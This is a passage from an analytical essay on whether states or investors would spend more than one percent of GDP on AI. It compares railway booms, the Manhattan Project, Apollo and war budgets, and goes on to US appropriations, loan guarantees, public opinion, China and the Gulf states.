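
The one percent ceiling applies to a single training run, while these booms spread spending over many companies and hundreds of projects. The average British railway project cost about £0.5 million, or 0.1 percent of GDP. One of the largest, the line from London to Birmingham, cost about £5 million in the 1830s, or one percent of a year's GDP, but construction took five years, so spending averaged about 0.2 percent a year. A $1 trillion cluster built over two years would cost about 1.7 percent of US GDP a year, eight times that share. The Northern Pacific would have cost slightly more than the London and Birmingham relative to the economy, and Cooke couldn't raise the money.

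Mergers produced some very large companies. By the end of 1850 the London and North Western Railway had more capital than the Bank of England, whose £14.6 million was about 2.7 percent of GDP. But the railway's capital was the accumulated cost of several companies' networks, built over some twenty years.

None of these booms is a precedent for private investors putting several percent of GDP into one project within a few years, but that is only weak evidence that they wouldn't do so for AI. Doubling the budget for a railway between two cities didn't make it twice as useful, so investors had good reason to build elsewhere. With AI, training one model with ten times the compute may produce something that ten smaller models can't. Companies are also much larger relative to the economy now. In the early 1840s, all British corporations together were worth about £220 million, a little under half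 of GDP, whereas a single technology company worth $4 trillion equals about 13 percent of US GDP.

The stronger reason for caution is that chips lose their value quickly. Revenue per mile on British railways took eleven years to recover, and the track was still there when it did. In that time, the owner of a cluster would have had to replace chips with a five-year life twice. If demand came ten years late, the buildings and power supply, about a third of the cost of a $1 trillion cluster, might still be useful. The rest would be nearly worthless, and whoever bought the site out of bankruptcy would have to pay for new chips. Better algorithms and trained models could outlast the hardware, and since they cost almost nothing to copy, the public might benefit even if the investors lost everything.

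## What states have spent in wars and on crash programs

Private investors have never put several percent of GDP into one project, even during booms, but governments can tax, borrow and requisition. During the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its output on the military. Its biggest crash programs for a single technology took a much smaller share, and Cotra based her one percent ceiling on two of them.

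### Crash programs and wars compared

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program first landed people on the moon in 1969. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress, puts each at 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share of today's GDP would be about $120 billion. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds the same share for the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it spent about half its money. Stine gives 1946 as the peak year, but the project had done most of its spending by then.

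Cotra's figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo were higher than Ord's and Stine's. She put the Manhattan Project's total at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, while Ord's total up to August 1945 is $1.83 billion, or 0.75 percent. Her average for Apollo's four peak years, 0.9 percent of GDP, is more than double Stine's figure for the most expensive year and closer to NASA's whole budget. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which implies about 0.6 percent of GDP for the agency, and *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the agency's peak at 0.8 percent. With the lower figures, Cotra's reasoning would have led to a ceiling nearer half a percent.

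Wars have cost far more. In *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, Daggett (2010) counts only the cost of military operations, not veterans' benefits, interest on war debt or aid to allies. For the two world wars, he measures how far Army and Navy spending rose above its average for the three years before each war. The last column below converts each share of GDP to dollars, using a GDP of $30 trillion.

| Program or war | Peak year | Share of US GDP | Same share today |
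|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.4 percent | $0.12 trillion |
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.4 percent | $0.12 trillion |
| Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations | 2008 | 1.2 percent | $0.36 trillion |
| Vietnam War | 1968 | 2.3 percent | $0.7 trillion |
| Korean War | 1952 | 4.2 percent | $1.3 trillion |
| First World War | 1919 | 13.6 percent | $4.1 trillion |
| Second World War | 1945 | 35.8 percent | $10.7 trillion |

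Total U.S. defense spending, including what the country would have spent in peacetime, was 37.5 percent of GDP in 1945 and 13.2 percent in 1952. The 1952 figure was about three times the cost of the fighting in Korea, because the United States was also building up its forces elsewhere. That buildup is a closer precedent for an AI race than the Second World War is, because it prepared the country against the Soviet Union, a rival it wasn't openly fighting.

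Governments paid for much of this with debt. According to Situational Awareness, Britain borrowed more than 100 percent of its GDP in each world war, and the United States borrowed more than 60 percent in the second, equivalent to about $18 trillion today. As with the British railway figure, these totals compare several years of borrowing with one year of output. Over the six years of the Second World War, Britain borrowed an average of at least 17 percent of GDP a year. Aschenbrenner cites this borrowing as a precedent for spending $1 trillion a year on AI. It shows how much a state can raise in an emergency, but it paid for entire armed forces.

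### Why the bomb took so small a share

The Manhattan Project cost the United States as much as nine days of World War II. Ord calculates that the country spent three times as much on tanks and nearly three times as much on clothing. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the bomb at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the $3.3 trillion cost of the whole war.

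The US government had good reason to spend more on the Manhattan Project if that would have produced a bomb sooner. If doubling the project's budget had ended the war nine days earlier, the savings in military spending would have covered the extra cost, even without counting any lives saved. This assumes that the bomb determined when the war ended, which historians still debate, but the government hoped it would shorten the war.

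The atomic bomb project got money easily once the United States had entered the war. By the spring of 1942, according to the Department of Energy (2010), it had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time." Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from that September, knew he would have the money as long as the White House supported him.

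The engineering was much harder. One type of bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. With the equipment of 1940, a single magnetic separator would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. Another method would have required tens of thousands of centrifuges. A third forced uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes, and at first nobody could make a good enough barrier.

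Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work, so the Manhattan Project paid for several at once, and also for a second type of bomb that used plutonium. It fixed the designs of its factories before the research was complete. These choices saved time but cost a lot of money. Ord reports that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium one, yet the project finished its first bomb of each type within three days of the other.

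Once the project was paying for every promising route, extra money could do less. Scientific work accounted for only 8 percent of the cost, but the country had few suitable scientists, and the military also needed them for radar and other work. Ord doubts that any country could have found many more top scientists before the war ended.

Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* reports the physicist Edward Teller's view that Groves made a serious mistake in choosing the gas method over centrifuges. Teller thought the choice wasted more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. This is one participant's judgment, reported secondhand, and the wartime centrifuges had practical faults that engineers fixed only later. But if Teller was right, a bad technical choice caused the delay, and a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

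The Manhattan Project needed the same workers and materials as other war programs. The government rationed steel, copper and aluminum, and gave each program a priority rating. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, wrote in its official history that the pace of work depended largely on these ratings. The project's general rating rose in steps from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-1 in July 1944, though from September 1942 the project could claim the higher AAA rating for critical items.

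The Manhattan Project was also short of labor. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and because so many left, roughly half a million worked on it at some point. The Manhattan District had to borrow electricians from other employers for 90 days at a time, and the government made other war plants release machinists over their employers' objections. More money wouldn't have created more machinists. Higher priority might have sped the project up somewhat, but it would have set back other weapons programs.

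The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 percent of GDP reflects what the bomb cost to build, and it is a poor guide to the most that a frightened government would spend on one technology. The United States would probably have paid much more. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost about $400 million. It cost about $2 billion (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*), and the government kept paying while hiding the overruns from most of Congress. Even if the bomb had cost ten times as much, it would have taken about 4 percent of GDP in its peak year, a tenth of wartime defense spending.

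### Putting a price on a military lead

Some people think AI could give the first state to build it enough military power to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. If so, a government should be willing to spend as much on winning the race as it would to avoid losing a war. The idea has reached Washington, where a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation in November 2024 (Berg and Ho).

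The price of an earlier victory gives a rough idea of what such a lead might be worth. By Ord's figures, the Second World War cost the United States 162 times as much as the bomb, or about 120 percent of a year's GDP. That would be $36 trillion today, and the country was evidently willing to pay at least that much to win. The most that a government should pay for a better chance of leading in AI is then

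$36 trillion × d × l × a.

Here d is the chance that AI gives its first owner decisive military power, l is the chance that the lead lasts long enough to matter, and a is how much the spending raises the chance of being first. The values below are illustrative.

| Power is decisive (d) | Lead lasts (l) | Added chance of being first (a) | Worth spending | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
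| 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 points | $7.2 trillion | 24 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 20 points | $1.1 trillion | 3.6 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 5 points | $0.27 trillion | 0.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 5 points | $0.09 trillion | 0.3 percent |

A government that was certain of the first two steps could justify spending on a wartime scale. The amount in the second row barely covers the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster, and the amount in the third is below one percent of GDP. These amounts exclude any economic benefit. A government could also value victory at far more than $36 trillion, since the United States might have paid more to win the war if it had needed to.

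### How long the advantage would last

The Soviet Union tested its own nuclear bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The test ended a monopoly that American officials had expected to last.

Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but even perfect secrecy could not have hidden its success after Hiroshima. Until then, any government considering a bomb had to worry that it would spend a fortune and get nothing. Once everyone knew that a bomb was possible, the Soviet Union immediately expanded its program. A state that built transformative AI would also show its rivals that it could be done. They might then steal the model itself, which is a computer file and much easier to move than a uranium plant.

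The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did, but this didn't give it lasting control over its rival. Wellerstein adds that the American nuclear program languished for much of that time. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1945, today's main rivals have nuclear weapons. AI would be decisive against them only if it could stop them from using those weapons, or if they at least believed it could.

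AI might still produce a longer lead than the bomb did, because it can speed up AI research, whereas a nuclear weapon can't help design the next one. AI could also improve almost every other weapon. The history of the bomb is a reason to keep l, the chance that the lead lasts, well below 100 percent, but a government can't infer from it how far below.

### Whether leaders would see it coming

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government set up a committee, which made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940. The committee's head later filed away a British report that explained how to build a bomb, without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

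Roosevelt also committed the money in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further permission, which created what economists call a real option. He gave final approval in December 1942, a year after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the three years after September 1942, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as in the three years before.

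It also took a shock to get Apollo funded. Congress agreed in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space. A rival's progress in AI may cause no such obvious shock, or may cause one only when the rival has nearly won.

Governments also respond to threats that don't exist. The United States began its atomic bomb program because it feared a German bomb, but Germany never committed the resources needed to build one. Leaders who overestimate a rival's progress in AI could likewise spend several percent of GDP competing with a country that isn't making a similar effort.

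### How large a national AI project could be

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how much a national project could speed up AI development. They assumed that the American government would start the project, pool private companies' AI chips, and spend about as large a share of GDP on it as it spent on the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks. They also assumed strong political support.

The upper budget, set at NASA's 0.8 percent of GDP, was about $244 billion a year. If 80 percent went to hardware, each dollar bought 30 percent more computation every year, and the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, three years of purchases would support a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips and a run of 3 × 10^29 operations.

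The estimate was a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and 500 times as much as the largest run at the time. That would be about two years ahead of the trend but still seven orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation assumed in GATE, although better algorithms would close part of that gap.

The project would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of that size usually take around five years to build, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority, much as priority ratings did for the Manhattan Project.

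Berg and Ho point out that, as a share of GDP, the project would cost less each year than NASA did during Apollo, though about twice as much as Apollo itself. At $244 billion a year, it would cost $732 billion over three years. If the chips last two years, a 100-day training run would account for about $100 billion of that, or 0.3 percent of GDP, which is well under Cotra's ceiling for a single run.

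Much of the gain would come from the government's authority. Berg and Ho estimate that just combining the country's chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, putting it about a year ahead. Private spending has grown since they wrote, and the hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure for 2026 is about three times the share of GDP they assumed, although some of it goes abroad or to other uses. A government that took over enough of the country's chips could run a huge project without raising total spending.

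The estimate leaves out some serious difficulties. A sudden increase in orders would raise chip prices, and a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, could cut off the supply. Developers also need time to test their methods on medium-sized runs before a very large one, as OpenAI found when GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort than expected. If the government took as long to commit as it did after Einstein's letter, it would lose more than the two years the project was supposed to gain.

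A government that wanted ten times as much computing power would have to spend about 8 percent of GDP a year at the same prices. It would first have to pay for new chip factories, because Berg and Ho's project already uses roughly all the AI chips that the United States would have. Situational Awareness estimates that a large chip factory costs about $20 billion and that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of such factories. It puts the total cost, including memory and other parts, at perhaps more than $1 trillion.

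A state that spent far above one percent of GDP on AI would most plausibly spend it on building factories, much as the Manhattan Project did. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. But to justify building AI factories, the government would have to believe that a smaller project was likely to fail and that the race would still be undecided when the factories were ready.

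### The threat of sabotage

A state that tried to dominate AI would also give its rivals a reason to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would respond with sabotage. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack power plants or even bomb data centers. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that an American Manhattan Project for AI could stay secret, and they expect that China would try to stop it.

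In the second row of the earlier table, the trillion-dollar cluster had an expected military value of $1.1 trillion. If sabotage would destroy all of that value, a 7 percent chance of sabotage would make the cluster a bad investment. If the government also counted the $2.7 trillion that the cluster was worth to the American economy in the running example, it could accept up to about a 74 percent chance of sabotage. The risk of a wider war would lower that limit. A 3 percent chance of a war as costly as the Second World War would cancel the whole military gain.

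Sabotage has at least partly worked against a weapons program before. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from one plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged that plant and destroyed its stocks. Ord says it isn't clear whether enough heavy water reached Germany. An AI project with one irreplaceable computing cluster would have the same weakness. The American bomb project was much less vulnerable because it had several routes to a bomb.

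However, the Allies were already at war with Germany. The Soviet Union learned about the American bomb project early and chose to copy it. After the war, the United States didn't attack the Soviet program, even though it alone had nuclear weapons. A rival might hold back in the same way if it feared retaliation or thought it could catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that permanent domination is much worse than getting a bomb a few years late, so a rival would take bigger risks to prevent it.

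Rivals also need to know when to act. A cluster that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but an observer can't easily tell what its owner is training on it. An important advance might also come from a better algorithm that requires no new construction. Governments can misjudge even large projects. Ord finds that Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German bomb program, although they put great effort into sabotaging it. A rival could likewise attack an AI project too late to matter, or attack one that was no threat.

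A government could also protect its project by spreading training over several sites, keeping copies of its models and strengthening its defenses. An attack would then delay the project without ending it. But building a second $1 trillion cluster as a backup would take another 3 percent of GDP without producing a better model. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a bid for dominance less valuable, but a government that went ahead might spend more because of it.

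## Whether legislatures would approve more than one percent of GDP

An American president who wanted the government to build a huge AI cluster would need Congress to provide the money. By the forecasts in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), one percent of US GDP is about $320 billion a year. (CBO is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of federal programs for Congress.)

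| Federal budget, 2026 | Amount | One percent of GDP as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All spending that needs a yearly vote | $1,880 billion | 17 percent |
| Defense part of that spending | $885 billion | 36 percent |
| Everything else in it | $996 billion | 32 percent |
| Interest on the national debt | $1,039 billion | 31 percent |
| Corporate income tax revenue | $404 billion | 79 percent |

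One percent of GDP is also more than the roughly $200 billion a year the government spends on all research and development. Only a small part of that goes to AI. In the mid-2020s civilian agencies spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, and the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Spending one percent of GDP on AI would mean raising these amounts about twentyfold.

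### Yearly votes and borrowed money

Programs such as Social Security continue under permanent law, but most others stop unless Congress appropriates new money for them each year. An appropriation has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Congress often misses its deadlines. The next one is December 11, 2026, according to *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), a guide to the lame-duck session by the law firm WilmerHale.

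Congress sometimes caps total yearly appropriations by law, as it did for 2024 and 2025. Under a cap, a new AI program would have to take money from existing ones. Without one, Congress can borrow, but the 2026 deficit is $1.85 trillion, or 5.8 percent of GDP, against a 50-year average of 3.8 percent. Borrowing another $320 billion a year for ten years at 4.3 percent interest would add about $140 billion to the yearly interest bill. The House Budget Committee points out that interest already costs more than defense. To avoid borrowing, Congress would have to raise about 12 percent more from individual income taxes.

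One percent of GDP is still possible. In April 2026 President Trump requested an increase in defense funding almost twice that large. CBO calculates that his request would raise the total by $599 billion in 2027, to $1.5 trillion. It included $350 billion mainly for the defense industry and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure. But the Pentagon would spend that money over many years, with a peak of $113 billion in 2029. Even if all of it went to AI, that would be about 0.3 percent of GDP in the peak year.

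Trump wanted Congress to provide the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Democrats will hold the majority in both houses from January 2027, so he would need their votes.

An emergency program would avoid some of these obstacles. Money that Congress designates as emergency funding doesn't count toward the legal limits, and Congress provided $127 billion of it in 2025. Congress can approve much more in a crisis, as in March 2020, when the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a pandemic relief law that cost about $2 trillion, roughly a tenth of GDP. But that law helped nearly every household, whereas an AI program would pay a handful of companies.

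Secrecy helps less with a program this large. The government hid the Manhattan Project inside the Army's budget, but even at its peak the project took only about one percent of wartime defense spending. A program costing one percent of today's GDP would equal more than a third of the defense budget and about three times the combined budget of the American intelligence agencies, so most members of Congress would notice it.

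### Support that needs less cash

The government could also help a private company pay for the cluster. A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Since 1990 the federal budget has recorded the expected loss on a guarantee instead of the amount of the loan. Suppose the government guaranteed $800 billion of borrowing for the trillion-dollar cluster, with a 30 percent chance of default, after which lenders would recover half their money. The recorded cost would be

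$800 billion × 0.30 × 0.50 = $120 billion,

or about 0.4 percent of GDP. If officials put the chance of default at 10 percent, the cost would fall to $40 billion, and fees from the borrower could lower it further. Congress would have to authorize the guarantee and pay any expected cost that the fees didn't cover. If the borrower then defaulted, the government would owe $400 billion, and the law already lets it pay such losses without another vote. A guarantee could therefore cost taxpayers more than one percent of GDP although Congress had never voted for that much.

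A purchase commitment would guarantee the company a customer and make lenders more willing to finance the cluster. Federal agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so a large commitment over several years would need its own law. The Defense Department set a small precedent in 2025, when it promised the rare-earth mining company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and bought shares in it.

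Legislatures need to approve a tax break only once. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. About $680 billion of the trillion-dollar cluster would be computing equipment, so at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company with enough profits would save $143 billion in tax immediately. Without this rule, it would save the same amount over five years, so at a 10 percent discount rate the rule is worth about $24 billion to the company.

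A tax credit is much more generous because it reduces the tax bill itself. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the 35 percent credit for chip factories to AI data centers. If the full cost of a $1 trillion cluster qualified, the credit would be worth $350 billion, slightly more than one percent of GDP. Congress would have to pass the extension, but the company wouldn't have to ask for more money each year.

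The government can also buy shares. In 2025 it converted grants that Congress had already approved for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Trump raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies in June 2026, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case. In an October interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading developers but said of buying shares, "I might." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in that company.

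Altman's version of the idea wouldn't pay for any computing. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes his suggestion that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to public funds. The companies would get no cash in return, though they might get political support, since voters would share in the profits. If the government bought newly issued shares instead, the companies would get cash, but Congress would have to provide it.

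Emergency powers let a president act without a new law, but they provide little money. Even if a president used the Defense Production Act to give an AI project priority for chips and turbines, the government would still have to pay for them. When Congress refused to fund most of a border wall in 2019, Trump declared an emergency and tried to redirect about $7 billion from other programs. One percent of GDP is more than 40 times that amount.

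### The dispute over a federal backstop

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, when its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. At a conference that month, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make the borrowing cheaper. White (2025), in *OpenAI Seeks $1T in US Loan Guarantees*, treated this as a request for guarantees for a $1 trillion expansion, a stronger claim than her remarks supported.

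She took the word back within hours and said OpenAI wasn't seeking a government guarantee. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

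OpenAI later looked for private backing. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of debt for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio and was also considering $350 billion of chip financing. A guarantee from Nvidia is weaker than a federal one because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt Nvidia as well as OpenAI.

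Politicians have continued to promise that taxpayers won't rescue the industry. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote a House resolution against giving AI companies or their lenders extra money or exceptional regulatory help. He and Maxine Waters unveiled it on October 28, but Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that it isn't binding. In November, Schiff (2026) made the same promise in *No AI company is too big to fail*, arguing that companies and investors may be taking large risks because they expect a rescue like the one in 2008.

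The 2008 bank bailout is a good reason to doubt such promises. The House rejected a $700 billion bailout on September 29, share prices plunged, and four days later the House approved a revised version. The bailout was nearly 5 percent of GDP, though the government got most of the money back and the final cost was about $31 billion. Casar warns in his resolution that an AI collapse could do as much damage as the last financial crisis. If he is right, a future Congress would be under the same pressure.

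A bailout after a crash would mostly pay for clusters that companies had already built. But if lenders expected a bailout, they would charge less interest, which could raise spending before the crash.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that government help has already begun in less obvious forms. They cite a bill the Senate passed in November that would make data centers easier to build, and financial regulators' decision to exempt some data center debt from important rules. "Bailout" seems too strong for a change in permitting, which helps profitable companies as much as failing ones. But both measures would make it easier to build or finance a large cluster without any appropriation.

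### What voters think

Americans are wary of AI, which is close to the opposite of the attitude a government would need from the public for a race with China. When the Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 how AI's growing use in daily life made them feel, 50 percent were more concerned than excited and 10 percent more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

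Data centers are particularly unpopular. Stan reports that when TIME asked Trump about a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building them, he answered that they lower local taxes. Electricity bills are a major reason for the opposition. GZERO Media attributes Abigail Spanberger's win in Virginia's 2025 governor's race partly to her linking high bills to the idea that data centers should "pay their fair share."

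In November 2026 voters turned this opposition into law. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. These places aren't typical, since people are more likely to organize a vote where a data center has already caused a dispute. But the result was lopsided enough to worry investors. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

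Writers disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts the Democrats at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

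An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a voter can name many major factors, and someone who cares about AI may have preferred the same party for other reasons.

None of these polls included a question about whether the government should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. People who don't want a data center in their town might still support a national program on a distant military base, particularly if they thought China was ahead. But the new Congress seems more likely to restrict AI companies than to pay them. Hashim expects it to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. WilmerHale expects hearings on safety and on the companies' financial ties to the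 administration.

Legislatures can also limit spending they don't fund. A two-year ban on construction could cancel the two-year gain that justified the trillion-dollar cluster, even if private investors had already agreed to fund all of it.

### China and the Gulf states

China's leaders don't face a comparable vote. The National People's Congress approves the government's budget every March and has never rejected one, and much of the money for technology comes from outside the budget. State-owned banks lend to favored industries. Local governments offer cheap land, electricity and tax breaks. The state also sets up guidance funds, which invest public money in companies and try to attract private investors.

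One percent of China's GDP is about 1.4 trillion yuan, or $200 billion. In 2025 Bank of China promised AI companies and their suppliers 1 trillion yuan over five years, and the government announced a venture fund that aims to invest 1 trillion yuan in technology over 20 years. A state chip fund created in 2024 has another 344 billion yuan. If the chip fund spends that over five years, the three together will provide about 320 billion yuan a year, or a little over 0.2 percent of GDP. Not all of that money will go to AI, but other banks and local governments will also contribute.

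China also tends to spend less than it announces. By early 2020 guidance funds had raised less than half of their 11 trillion yuan target. Local governments now have less to contribute, because their income from selling land-use rights fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. In late 2024 Beijing had to approve a plan to refinance 10 trillion yuan of their hidden debts.

China's leaders could approve spending one percent of GDP far more easily than Congress could, but American export controls probably limit China more than money does. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so a Chinese program costing several percent of GDP would have to spend much of its money on learning to make better chips, and each dollar would buy less computing power. The United States has let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue,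 but WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question those decisions closely.

The Gulf monarchies can also spend without a legislative vote, and their sovereign wealth funds hold roughly $5 trillion. Their economies are small enough that the funds could easily spend more than one percent of GDP (about $5 billion for the United Arab Emirates), but a $1 trillion cluster would use a fifth of the funds' combined assets, and the chips would need American approval.

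### What could change the answer

A rival's visible breakthrough is the most familiar way to win over a reluctant Congress. The Soviet Union's early lead in space persuaded Congress to pay for Apollo, but even then the space program cost less than one percent of GDP. A breakthrough in AI might frighten people more if it threatened their jobs or the country's defenses. But it could also be hard to see, and companies seeking federal money would have a reason to exaggerate it.

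War would make legislatures much more likely to approve the spending. If U.S. defense spending returned to its 1952 share of GDP, it would be about $4.2 trillion a year, and an AI program costing one percent of GDP would take less than a tenth of that. Military leaders would still have to prefer AI to ships and missiles that they could use sooner.

A disaster caused by AI could lead Congress either to spend more on AI or to restrict it. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress unanimously approved $40 billion in emergency spending, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, although orders had already been falling. The response to an AI disaster would probably depend on whom people blamed. It would strengthen the case for a national program if an enemy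 had attacked with AI, and for a ban if an American developer had lost control of its own system.

AI could also make the program affordable by raising tax revenue. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, collecting $320 billion a year from AI profits would require about $1.5 trillion in additional profits, equal to 43 percent of all domestic corporate profits today. Broader economic growth could raise the same amount. Federal revenue is 17.5 percent of GDP, and if that share stayed the same, an economy about 6 percent larger would bring in another $320 billion. By then, private companies might be able to pay for the cluster themselves, and voters who had lost their jobs would also want the money.

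### How Apollo lost its support

Legislatures would also have to keep funding any program that lasts several years. Apollo's annual budget fell by a third in the three years before the first moon landing.

| Year | Apollo's budget | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4 percent |
| 1969 | $2.0 billion | 0.2 percent |
| 1972 | $0.6 billion | 0.05 percent |

Apollo's funding fell partly because NASA had finished developing the rockets and building the launch sites. The Vietnam War and new social programs were also competing for money, and the main reason for the program was gone once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the moon. NASA canceled three planned landings in 1970, and the last astronauts left the moon in December 1972.

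Apollo was less popular in the 1960s than people now remember, and in most polls a majority of Americans didn't think it was worth the cost. Congress funded it for years anyway, so the unpopularity of data centers doesn't rule out a large AI program. But Apollo's lack of broad support made it easy to cut once its purpose seemed complete.

An AI program would be more likely to lose funding before it was finished if it depended on chip factories and power plants that took years to build. If a five-year program had a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the four votes after the first, it would have only a 66 percent chance of getting all its money. Congress could reduce the risk by providing several years of funding at once, as it did for roads and other public works in 2021. But a later Congress can cancel any money the government hasn't yet committed, and in his 2027 budget Trump asked Congress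 to cancel $20 billion of that public works funding.
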